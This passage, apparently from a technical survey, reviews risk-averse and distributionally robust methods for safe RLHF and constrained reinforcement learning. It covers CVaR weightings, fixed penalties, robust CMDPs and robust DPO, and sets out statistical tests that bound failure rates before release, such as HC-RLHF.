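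This property is odd for a method meant to account for severity, but it may suit the available data, because cost models trained on pairwise comparisons rank responses by harmfulness more reliably than they measure how harmful each one is.

### Comparing the weightings

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three seeds for each of seven weightings. Before this stage, 55% of its responses to BeaverTails test prompts were safe. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which of two models gave the less harmful response. In the table, "±" shows the standard deviation across seeds.

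| Method or weighting | Safe responses | HarmBench, against Safe RLHF: better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (average limit) | 93% ± 0 | |
| Equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| VaR (a band around the 90th percentile) | 88% ± 10 | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| CVaR (worst tenth) | 97% ± 0 | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Linear, $2q$ | 94% ± 3 | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| Power, $3q^2$ | 96% ± 1 | 30% / 49% / 21% |
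| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28% / 52% / 20% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% ± 0 | 25% / 50% / 26% |

The CVaR weighting had the largest share of safe responses and very little variation. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's by about 9% of Safe RLHF's improvement over the starting model, but the cost of its worst tenth was lower. One would expect this trade-off from a limit on the tail. The VaR weighting varied most and, on average, did not improve on Safe RLHF even at the quantiles it was meant to target.

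CVaR's four-point advantage is limited evidence for several reasons. The cost model that judged the responses was also used in training, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would also score well. The CVaR, VaR and linear policies all scored lower than Safe RLHF on the reward model's measure of helpfulness. The training algorithms also differed, since RAD used a simple policy-gradient method and Safe RLHF used PPO with a critic. RAD with equal weights is the better control for the algorithm, but its 92% result varied by five points across seeds.

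CVaR's advantage nearly disappears on HarmBench, which does not use the shared cost model. It won 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 25%, with standard deviations of seven or eight points. The power and exponential weightings did better, each winning about 30% and losing about 20%. These weightings emphasize the tail without ignoring everything else, and Chittepu and colleagues found them about as helpful as Safe RLHF. They look like the best choices in this experiment. But win rates do not measure how many responses were harmful, because two models can tie by both refusing or both complying.

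The results also lack a confidence guarantee like the one in Chittepu and colleagues' earlier high-confidence method, which trains against a pessimistic cost limit and then tests the finished model.

### Making the worst cases the objective

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) maximizes the average reward of the worst $\alpha$ share of responses, without setting a limit on this tail. It uses one reward model instead of separate scores for help and harm.

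Training only on failures from the start would give the model few good responses to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive or harmless text. They train on whole batches at first, then gradually discard the better responses until only the worst share remains. They tested the method on two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. One task was to continue positive and negative film reviews in a positive tone, and the other was to continue texts of varying toxicity in a harmless way. They report that the method beat ordinary RLHF, most clearly on the most negative prompts.

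One of their examples shows that such a score can miss a contradiction. The prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off at "The acting". The ordinary RLHF model's continuation scored −1.50. The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved" and scored +0.69. This continuation is positive, as the task required, but it clashes with the earlier part of the review.

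*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* makes the tolerance an input, so that whoever runs the model can choose $\alpha$ for each use. A small network mixes five sets of additional attention weights according to $\alpha$, which adds about 1% to the number of parameters. A second network predicts the cutoff $t$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for each prompt and tolerance. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, trained at $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the values in between. The table gives the average harmlessness score of the worst $\alpha$ share of responses, where higher is safer:

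| Policy | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.4$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy with adjustable $\alpha$ | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| A separate policy for each $\alpha$ | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One policy trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One policy trained at $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

The adjustable policy nearly matches the separately trained ones, as its designers intended, but so does the single policy trained at 0.1. The single policy's scores are at most 0.06 below those of the adjustable policy, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Being able to adjust a policy's caution is useful only if more caution makes the policy worse in some other way, such as by making it less helpful. The scores measure only harmlessness, so they cannot reveal such a tradeoff. A test that also measured helpfulness would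 give a better idea of whether an adjustable policy is needed.

These methods always have a permitted policy, but improving the worst 5% of responses as far as possible may still leave them unacceptable. The objective doesn't define what is acceptable, so a team with a definite threshold has to check it separately after training. An adjustable tolerance is also a risk, since a user could raise $\alpha$ to make the model less careful. The paper recommends that high-stakes services restrict users to a tested range and log their choices.

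### A fixed penalty in place of a multiplier

Pandit and colleagues keep a constraint but drop the moving multiplier. With $J_R$ as the average reward and $J_C$ as the average cost minus its limit, they maximize

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)\big)_+$$

for a fixed $\lambda$. A short argument shows why this can work. Any policy within the limit pays no penalty, so the best penalized policy must score at least as well as the best permitted one. If the average rewards of two policies can never differ by more than $W$, the best penalized policy can gain at most $W$ by exceeding the limit. Its penalty is therefore at most $W$, and its excess cost is at most $W/\lambda$.

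With $W = 10$, for example, $\lambda = 100$ limits the excess to 0.1. Pandit and colleagues state the bound with the largest absolute reward in place of $W$. This is correct if rewards are never negative, but otherwise $W$ can be twice the largest absolute reward. The bound also applies only to the best policy, which training may not find.

With $\lambda = 30$, the cost model scored every response as safe, including those to prompts designed to defeat the safety training, but many responses became much less helpful. When $\lambda$ was allowed to vary between 3 and 10, many responses to those prompts were still unsafe. The loss of helpfulness at the higher setting departs from the theory, in which raising $\lambda$ beyond the value needed to enforce the limit should do no harm, because a policy within the limit incurs no penalty.

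Noise may explain the loss of helpfulness. Training measures the average cost on small batches, so a policy just within the limit will exceed it in nearly half of them. The policy is penalized for those batches and gets no offsetting reward for the others, so a larger $\lambda$ favors policies that stay further below the limit.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. To separate the two changes, they trained four policies and had people judge the responses:

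| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The prompts came from their own collection, which may favour their classifier. The new cost model alone helped more than the new penalty alone. The penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18 with the new one.

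A separate test suggests why. Pandit and colleagues trained their classifier on Safe RLHF's training data and compared the two cost models on 1,000 labelled responses. The old model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, while the classifier missed eight unsafe responses and flagged 22 safe ones. When a cost model flags nine in ten safe responses, stricter enforcement of its limit penalizes the policy mostly for harmless answers.

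## Training for conditions that differ from the training data

The training methods described so far rely on one simulator, one collection of prompts and one group of raters. A policy can stay within its limit under those conditions but exceed it when the environment, the users or the raters change. Training can account for such changes by using ambiguity sets. Researchers have developed this idea furthest for agents in simulators, where a changed environment is easiest to define.

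### Robust constrained decision processes

A robot trained in simulation later meets different friction, wind and wear. A robust CMDP represents this with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, an ambiguity set for the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The policy has to do well, and stay within its cost budget, for every set of probabilities $P$ in it:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[Z] \le b,$$

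where $R$ and $Z$ are the total reward and cost of an episode. Searching for the worst $P$ looks hopeless, because $P$ contains a separate distribution for every state and action. Most researchers therefore assume rectangularity: an imagined adversary picks the worst distribution for each state and action independently of all the others. An algorithm can then work out the worst-case future cost $C(s)$ one state at a time:

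$$C(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,C(s')\Big].$$

For a total-variation ball of radius $\rho$, the inner maximum moves a probability of $\rho$ from the next states with the lowest future cost to the one with the highest. Suppose an action leads to a state with no future cost 90% of the time and to a state with a future cost of 50 the other 10%, so the average is 5. If a third state has a future cost of 200 and $\rho = 0.05$, the worst case is $0.1 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 200 = 15$. A Kullback–Leibler or chi-square ball contains no distribution that reaches the third state unless the action could already lead there. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) point out in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* that without rectangularity, finding the best policy is NP-hard even with no constraint.

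The rectangularity assumption exaggerates danger because real causes affect many states at once. Suppose a drone flies through two gaps. Gusts from the left push it into a wall in the first gap, gusts from the right do so in the second, and each collision carries a penalty of 10. Between 30% and 70% of gusts come from the left, but the exact share is unknown. The expected total penalty is 10 whatever the share, because a wind that makes one gap more dangerous makes the other safer by the same amount. Under the rectangularity assumption, however, the share can differ between gaps, so the worst case is 70% left in the first and 70% right in the second, which gives an expected total penalty of 14.

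The effects of small radii also accumulate over long episodes. If the adversary can send the agent to a disastrous state with a probability of 0.1% at each step, it succeeds in 63% of 1,000-step episodes. A team that sets a radius per step should therefore check its effect over a whole episode.

### Separate worst cases for reward and cost

Paternain and colleagues' proof that replacing a constraint with a multiplier leaves the optimal value unchanged applies to a single environment. In a robust CMDP, the environment that is worst for reward may differ from the one that is worst for cost, and the proof then fails. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* shows this with a two-state example, which can be pictured as a machine that is either working or under inspection. Each step of work earns a reward of 1. Each inspection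 earns a safety credit of 1, and the machine then goes back to work. The agent can keep working or request an inspection, which starts with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and the expected credit must be at least 0.1, which acts like a limit on cost.

Reward is lowest if requests succeed 75% of the time, and credit is lowest if they succeed 25% of the time. If the probability were known, a policy with a credit of $v$ would have a reward of $2 - v$, which is a straight line. When each quantity has its own worst case, a policy with a worst-case credit of $v$ has a worst-case reward of

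$$\frac{3}{1+v} - 1,$$

and this curve sags below the straight line between its ends. The Lagrangian adds $\lambda$ times the credit to the reward. On a sagging curve, that sum is always highest at one of the two ends, where the agent either never requests an inspection or always does. The best memoryless policy that meets the requirement requests one 42% of the time and has a worst-case reward of 1.727, but no value of $\lambda$ selects it. The best value of the Lagrangian is 1.755, and the difference is the duality gap. (The paper's own calculation requires a credit of 1, but no policy in this example can guarantee more than 0.22.)

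A weighted coin toss before each episode would close this gap. If the agent never requests an inspection in 55% of episodes and always does in the other 45%, it guarantees a credit of 0.1 and a reward of 1.755. But the agent then has to remember the result of the toss for the whole episode, and most algorithms train policies that see only the current state. The paper also notes that a gap removes the guarantee that multiplier methods succeed, though they still may.

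### Methods with and without a multiplier

The paper's alternative, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), has no multiplier. In each round it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and its worst-case value on each constraint, and then does one of three things:

- If the policy violates a constraint by more than a small tolerance, RRPO improves that constraint and ignores reward.
- If the constraints hold but reward has fallen clearly below its target, RRPO improves reward.
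- If everything is within tolerance, RRPO saves the policy and makes its reward the new target.

The last step, if followed literally, would leave the algorithm stuck, because the saved policy would pass the same check in the next round. An implementation needs to set the target slightly above the reward it has just reached.

After $T$ rounds, the theory bounds both the lost reward and the constraint violation by a term of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest total-variation distance between two environments in the set. More training shrinks the first term but not the second. The guarantee is therefore weakest for large shifts, which are the main reason to use a robust method. The first version of the paper omitted the term in $c$, an error found during public review.

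In a small grid world, RRPO learned a longer path that stays safe when the floor is slippery, while a non-robust method took the shortest path. In a task where a car must climb a hill below a speed limit, RRPO incurred much less cost after gravity rose by 20%. Because both tests compared RRPO with non-robust methods, they show that planning for a change helps, but not whether avoiding the multiplier does. A third test, on a simulated running robot with an energy limit, compared RRPO with a robust multiplier method, and RRPO earned more reward within the limit.

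Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the multiplier and train an adversarial environment alongside the policy. They prove that the average error falls below $\epsilon$ after about $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, so halving the error takes eight times as many. But their adversary uses a single environment to worsen the reward and the constraint together. In the inspection example with $\lambda$ below 1, such an adversary does more damage by making inspections frequent. The policy that requests an inspection 42% of the time would then seem to have a credit of 0.27, although it can guarantee only 0.10. The sample bound also requires a small uncertainty set, with a radius proportional to $(1-\gamma)^4$, which is $10^{-8}$ times a constant at a discount factor of 0.99.

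### Remembering the budget

Ganguly and Ghosh show that memoryless policies can perform much worse than policies with memory in robust problems. In their example, an agent passes through one of two rooms at random and then enters a final room. One of the first two rooms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives a safety credit of 1. In the final room the agent chooses either a reward of 1 or a credit of 1, and its expected total credit must be at least 1. An agent that remembers which room it came through can choose whichever it lacks, so it always ends with one of each.

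A memoryless agent does equally well on average if it knows that each room has a probability of one half, because it can choose at random. If the probability can be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the agent has to choose the credit at least 70% of the time, and its worst-case reward drops to 0.6. Robust limits on average cost can therefore require an agent to track its cost so far, unlike ordinary limits.

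Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm, Robust Constrained Value Iteration (RCVI), therefore adds the remaining budget to the state. It works backwards from the end of the episode and solves a small linear program for each state and budget. For total-variation sets, an error of $\epsilon$ takes about

$$\frac{|S||A|H^5}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the number of steps. The reward guarantee compares RCVI only with policies that meet the requirement in every episode the adversary could produce, which are much more cautious than the constraint demands. In one of Ganguly and Ghosh's examples, the best policy of this kind has a reward of 0, while the constraint permits 0.5.

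The tests of RCVI used Garnet, a randomly generated problem with ten states, and a swimmer that moves between six islands. In the swimmer test, the environment sometimes reversed its transition probabilities. All five methods in the table train against Kullback–Leibler sets of radius 0.05.

| Method | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost (budget 4.5) | Garnet: reward | Garnet: cost (budget 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
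| RCVI | 5.5 | 4.4 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| RRPO | 5.0 | 6.0 | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| RNPG | 6.0 | 8.2 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| EPIRC-PGS | 14.1 | 9.2 | 20.5 | 22.8 |
| Robust CRPO | 12.8 | 11.5 | 31.2 | 24.1 |

Only RCVI stayed within budget, but Ganguly and Ghosh chose the budgets so that the memoryless methods would fail. With looser budgets, such as 7 for the swimmer and 25 for Garnet, all the methods found policies that stayed within budget and earned similar rewards. Tracking the budget therefore seems to matter mainly when the budget is tight.

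The theory does not explain these results, because the experiments used far fewer samples than it requires. The settings for the swimmer experiment give 12 million samples. The bound for Kullback–Leibler sets has an extra factor and comes to about $5 \times 10^{16}$ samples before constants and logarithms, even when the allowed error is 100 on a total that can reach 1,000.

### Noise in larger simulations

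Robots with continuous states need something cheaper. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, estimate the future reward and cost of each state after adding ten levels of noise to it, and combine the estimates with learned weights. They tested three safe reinforcement learning algorithms with and without this addition on simulated cart-pole and quadrotor tasks. The table shows how often each algorithm violated the constraints while a quadrotor followed a path:

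| Algorithm | Noisy sensors: without / with Fuz-RL | Disturbed actions: without / with Fuz-RL |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 48% / 28% | 81% / 64% |
| CUP | 4% / 4% | 37% / 33% |
| CPPO (uses CVaR) | 77% / 47% | 72% / 67% |

Violations usually fell, and reward usually rose or changed little, but a controller that still breaks its limits two thirds of the time is not safe. CPPO's results also show that using CVaR under training conditions does not guarantee protection under other conditions.

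Wan and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to a robust CMDP, but the proof doesn't seem to cover the algorithm they describe. The proof relies on weights that can give a combination of noise levels more weight than those levels have separately in total. The network that produces the weights ends in a softmax, so the weights add up to 1 and the combination is an ordinary weighted average. The gains may therefore come from training on noisy states in general rather than from planning for the worst case.

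### Users who send different prompts

For language models, most work on distribution shift starts from preference data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make both stages of RLHF robust, the training of the reward model and the training of the policy. For a prompt $x_i$ with a preferred response $y_i^+$ and a rejected one $y_i^-$, the usual loss of a reward model $r$ is

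$$\ell_i = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Ordinary training averages this over a batch of $n$ pairs. The robust version looks for the most damaging weights $q_i$ within a total-variation distance of $\rho$ from equal weights:

$$\max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^n \Big|q_i - \frac1n\Big| \le \rho, \quad q_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i = 1.$$

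The solution takes a total weight of $\rho$ from the pairs with the lowest losses and gives it to the pair with the highest. If the losses in increasing order are $\ell_{(1)}, \dots, \ell_{(n)}$ and $\rho n$ is a whole number smaller than $n$, the robust loss is

$$\rho\,\ell_{(n)} + \frac1n \sum_{i=\rho n + 1}^{n} \ell_{(i)}.$$

Except at ties, a small change to the reward model leaves the order of the losses unchanged, so the weights $q_i$ stay fixed and the gradient is $\sum_i q_i \nabla \ell_i$. Robust training is therefore ordinary training on reweighted examples. With ten pairs and $\rho = 0.2$, the two easiest pairs get a weight of 0, the hardest gets 0.3, and the other seven keep their 0.1.

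The hardest pair may be mislabeled. If the model correctly scores the "rejected" response 5 points higher, the loss is 5.0, compared with 0.13 for a pair the model gets right by 2 points. Reweighting can't separate unusual users from rater mistakes, and a larger radius gives more weight to both.

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 pairs, starting from Gemma-2B, a small open model. They tested the models on RewardBench, a separate benchmark that asks which of two responses is better. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with standard errors over five runs:

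| Radius | Safety | Reasoning | Average over all four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The best average gain, 0.6 points, is about the size of its standard error. At a radius of 0.2, reasoning improved by 4.6 points, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by 2.5 points and safety did not change. At a radius of 1.0, the models did no better than guessing on average. The large standard errors suggest that only some runs collapsed, and one published run at that radius did well on reasoning.

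The policies improved slightly more. Robust PPO with a radius of 0.1 raised accuracy on two other sets of preference pairs from 66.9% to 68.1% and from 59.9% to 61.6%. Mandal and colleagues also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With DPO, accuracy on the same two sets rose at best from 69.2% to 70.6% and from 61.1% to 64.4%.

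These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the best radius differed between methods and test sets and is known only from the test scores. Robust DPO also raised accuracy on data like its training data from 60.9% to 64.5%. Protection against shift would not normally produce such a gain, so concentrating on hard examples may help for other reasons.

### Known groups, and training that fits everything

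Group DRO puts weights on known groups instead of single examples, and minimizes the average loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for large neural networks, this improved accuracy on the worst group only with unusually strong regularization or early stopping. A large network can fit every training example, so the training loss approaches zero in every group. Group DRO then has almost no loss left to reduce, even if the network performs badly on new examples from the worst group.

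The same can happen with a safety constraint if a model has memorized good responses to its training prompts. A team can check for this by comparing the worst group's failure rate on training prompts with its rate on new ones.

Later work applied group weights to language models. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that computes a separate DPO loss for each group's preferences and trains the model under the weighting that makes the combined loss highest. The method requires knowing which group each preference came from, which many datasets do not record.

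### Raters with different preferences

Xu and colleagues minimize the worst-case DPO loss without using group labels. Their ambiguity set is a Wasserstein or Kullback–Leibler ball of distributions over the whole record of a comparison (the prompt, both responses and the rater's choice), so it includes populations of raters with different preferences.

For example, suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B. Let $m$ be the policy's preference for A on DPO's scale, so that the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ for a rater who chose A and $\ln(1 + e^{m})$ for one who chose B. Ordinary training gives $m = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. A Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.087 is just large enough to include an even split between raters. At that radius or larger, the best robust choice is $m = 0$, because its loss is the same whatever the raters prefer, while any other value has a higher loss under some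 population in the ball.

Robustness to raters can therefore make a policy indifferent wherever raters disagree. That may be reasonable for matters of taste, but if A is a refusal and B is a set of dangerous instructions that 30% of raters preferred, the robust policy no longer learns to favour the refusal.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies, the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. In one experiment, they trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on preferences from one scoring model and tested them on different reward objectives. They report that both robust variants consistently did better than ordinary DPO. Because scoring models stood in for people, the experiment tested a change of scoring criteria rather than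 a change of human raters.

### From a robust objective to a robust limit

RRPO, RCVI and Fuz-RL are meant to keep an agent within its limit when the environment changes. The methods of Mandal et al. and Xu et al. for language models are weaker, because they make the training objective robust but include no separate limit on harm.

A robust objective can even direct training away from harmful responses. In Mandal and colleagues' policy training, the prompts with the highest rewards lose their weight. If the reward model scores a detailed answer to a dangerous request highly, as helpfulness ratings can, that prompt drops out of the batch.

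A robust safety constraint for language models would need its own worst case. Let $r_i$ and $c_i$ be the expected reward and cost of the policy's responses to prompt $i$. Each training step would then follow

$$\sum_i q_i \nabla r_i - \lambda \sum_i p_i \nabla c_i,$$

where the weights $q_i$ favour prompts with low reward and the weights $p_i$ favour prompts with high cost. With ten prompts and a radius of 0.2, the dangerous request might have a weight of 0 in the first sum and 0.3 in the second.

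The duality gap that complicates robust CMDPs does not arise if only the prompts are uncertain and each response counts as a single action. For any fixed mixture of prompts, average reward and cost are both linear in the policy's response probabilities. The worst-case reward is then a minimum of linear functions, which is concave, and the worst-case cost is a maximum of linear functions, which is convex. Using a multiplier for the cost limit therefore leaves the optimal value unchanged as long as some policy is strictly within the limit, though the usual difficulty of training a network remains.

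The larger problem is that many batches contain no harmful responses to reweight. Reweighting also can't add a type of request that is missing from the data, so a team that expects new types has to collect or write examples before training.

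## Testing a trained policy: what a given number of trials can establish

A policy that satisfied its constraint during training may still violate it on new prompts. The policy may have overfitted to the training data, and the constraint measured in training was often a surrogate estimated from small batches. Training may also have stopped while the policy was over the limit, as it did in every Canary run on two of the robot tasks.

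Choosing among finished policies adds a further bias. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of a policy, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each on a separate set of 200 prompts. The version that looks safest will typically have about five failures, a measured rate of 2.5%, although it is no safer than the others. The team therefore needs to test the chosen version on data that played no part in training or selection.

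### Counting failures

For a chance constraint, the test has four steps:

1. Fix the threshold $\tau$, the tolerance $\alpha$, the error probability $\delta$ and the number of trials $n$ before seeing any results.
2. Draw $n$ cases independently from the distribution that the policy will face.
3. Run the policy once on each case and count the failures, $k$.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound $u$ on the failure rate, and release the policy only if $u \le \alpha$.

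The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the rate $u$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur with a probability of only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

A policy with a true failure rate above $\alpha$ then passes with a probability of at most $\delta$. With no failures, the equation becomes $(1-u)^n = \delta$, so the smallest test that anything can pass has

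$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

a formula that *ThinkJev* (2026) uses to decide where its own tests can start. At $\delta = 0.05$ this is about $3/\alpha$:

| Tolerance $\alpha$ | Trials needed if none fails |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

Greater confidence requires relatively few additional trials. Cutting $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% raises the number of trials in the third row only to 6,905. Lowering the tolerance makes testing much more expensive, especially if people have to read every response.

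The smallest test also rejects many good policies. With a tolerance of 0.1%, a policy that fails 0.05% of the time is twice as safe as it has to be, yet it gets through 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow some failures:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed for $\alpha$ = 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 31% |
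| 5 | About 10,500 | 57% |
| 12 | About 19,400 | 82% |

Repeating the small test after a failure makes a false pass more likely. A policy right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time the team draws another 2,995 cases, so it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts. The same problem arises if the team retrains after each failure, because one of ten slightly unsafe policies may pass by luck. A team that plans for ten attempts can run each at $\delta/10$, which keeps the total error probability at or below $\delta$. It still needs fresh cases for each attempt if earlier results influenced the retraining.

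Trials also have to be independent. Three responses to each of 1,000 prompts are not 3,000 independent trials. If the policy always fails on one prompt in a thousand, a test with 3,000 different prompts has about a 5% chance of missing the problem, but a test with 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance, however many responses the team samples for each prompt.

### Bounds for averages and tails

A limit on average cost needs a different bound. If every cost lies between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true mean from the sample mean $\bar Z$:

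$$\bar Z + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With costs between 0 and 100, 1,000 trials and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 3.9. A bound based on Student's t-distribution uses the sample's own standard deviation $s$ instead of the range:

$$\bar Z + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is about 1.65 here. For the policy that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes and nothing in the rest, $s$ is about 30 and the margin is 1.6.

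The t-based bound is tighter because it assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. This is a good approximation for large samples of ordinary costs, but a poor one when rare disasters account for most of the average cost. Suppose one episode in 5,000 costs a million and the rest cost nothing, which makes the true mean 200. About 82% of samples of 1,000 episodes contain no disaster. In those samples the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the bound is also zero, and the test is wrong 82% of the time instead of 5%. Hoeffding's bound remains valid, but its margin is about 38,700.

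Hoeffding's inequality is also a poor choice for bounding a failure rate. After 2,995 trials without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 2.2%, while the exact binomial limit is 0.1%.

Certifying CVaR requires an upper limit on the cost or some other assumption about its tail. Without one, an outcome too rare to appear in the test could have a cost high enough to make the CVaR arbitrarily large. If costs cannot exceed $B$, a team can fix a cutoff $t$ before the test and use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, by which CVaR is at most $t$ plus $1/\alpha$ times the average excess over $t$. Either of the bounds above applies to that average because it is an ordinary mean. But dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies the margin. With $B = 100$, $t = 20$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 episodes, Hoeffding's margin on the CVaR is 31.

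Counting failures can give a tighter bound. If none of the 1,000 episodes has a cost above 20, the binomial bound limits the share of episodes above 20 to 0.3%. The average excess over 20 is then at most $0.003 \times 80 = 0.24$, and the CVaR is at most $20 + 0.24/0.1 = 22.4$. This bound still depends on the highest possible cost. If that were 10,000 instead of 100, the same data would only limit the CVaR to about 319.

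### HC-RLHF: training with a test at the end

Chittepu and colleagues built such a test into their 2025 method for language models, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF). The method follows the Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019 for algorithms that must satisfy a constraint with high probability over the random draw of data.

The method first splits the prompts into one set for training and another for the safety test. Training maximizes reward under a limit $b$ on average cost, as Safe RLHF does, but with an added margin:

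$$\bar C + K s_C \le b, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here $\bar C$ and $s_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs of recent responses, $B$ is the batch size and $m$ is the number of prompts in the safety test. The margin compensates for checking the constraint repeatedly on the same training data, which makes the policy more likely to pass the safety test. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment.

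After training, the policy answers the prompts in the second set, and the cost model scores the answers. If the t-based upper bound on the mean cost is within the limit $b$, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Only this test supports the guarantee, so approximations in the training stage don't weaken it. The published algorithm compares the bound with zero, which is correct only for $b = 0$, so for any other limit an implementation has to subtract $b$ from the costs first.

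The training margin is much larger than the test requires. Chittepu and colleagues used $\delta = 0.1$, 4,000 test prompts and 32 responses per step on each of four processors. If $B$ is the total of 128, then $K$ is about 0.5, so the average cost during training must be half a standard deviation below the limit. The final test requires a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations.

They trained three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. According to the cost model, HC-RLHF produced fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two methods on 100 new prompts:

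| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tied | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF did better on both criteria, but with 100 prompts the differences in harmlessness are close to what chance could produce between equally harmless models.

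Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running the whole method 30 times on the smallest model, each time with 1,000 prompts resampled from the same data. All 30 policies passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate dataset. With 30 successes in 30 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the method's error rate is 9.5%, just under the 10% it permits. The real uncertainty is larger, because resampling makes the runs more alike than runs on new data would be. The experiment also never showed the safety test rejecting a policy. A policy trained to be far below the limit would pass almost any test, so a better check would use policies just above the limit and count how many pass.

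In another experiment, they trained Llama under limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each result comes from a single run.

The guarantee covers only average cost, so it sets no limit on how often responses are harmful. Chittepu and colleagues could have bounded that rate with the same 4,000 test prompts by also counting the harmful responses. For example, a count of 40 would give an upper limit of 1.3% at 95% confidence.

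### Choosing a threshold after training

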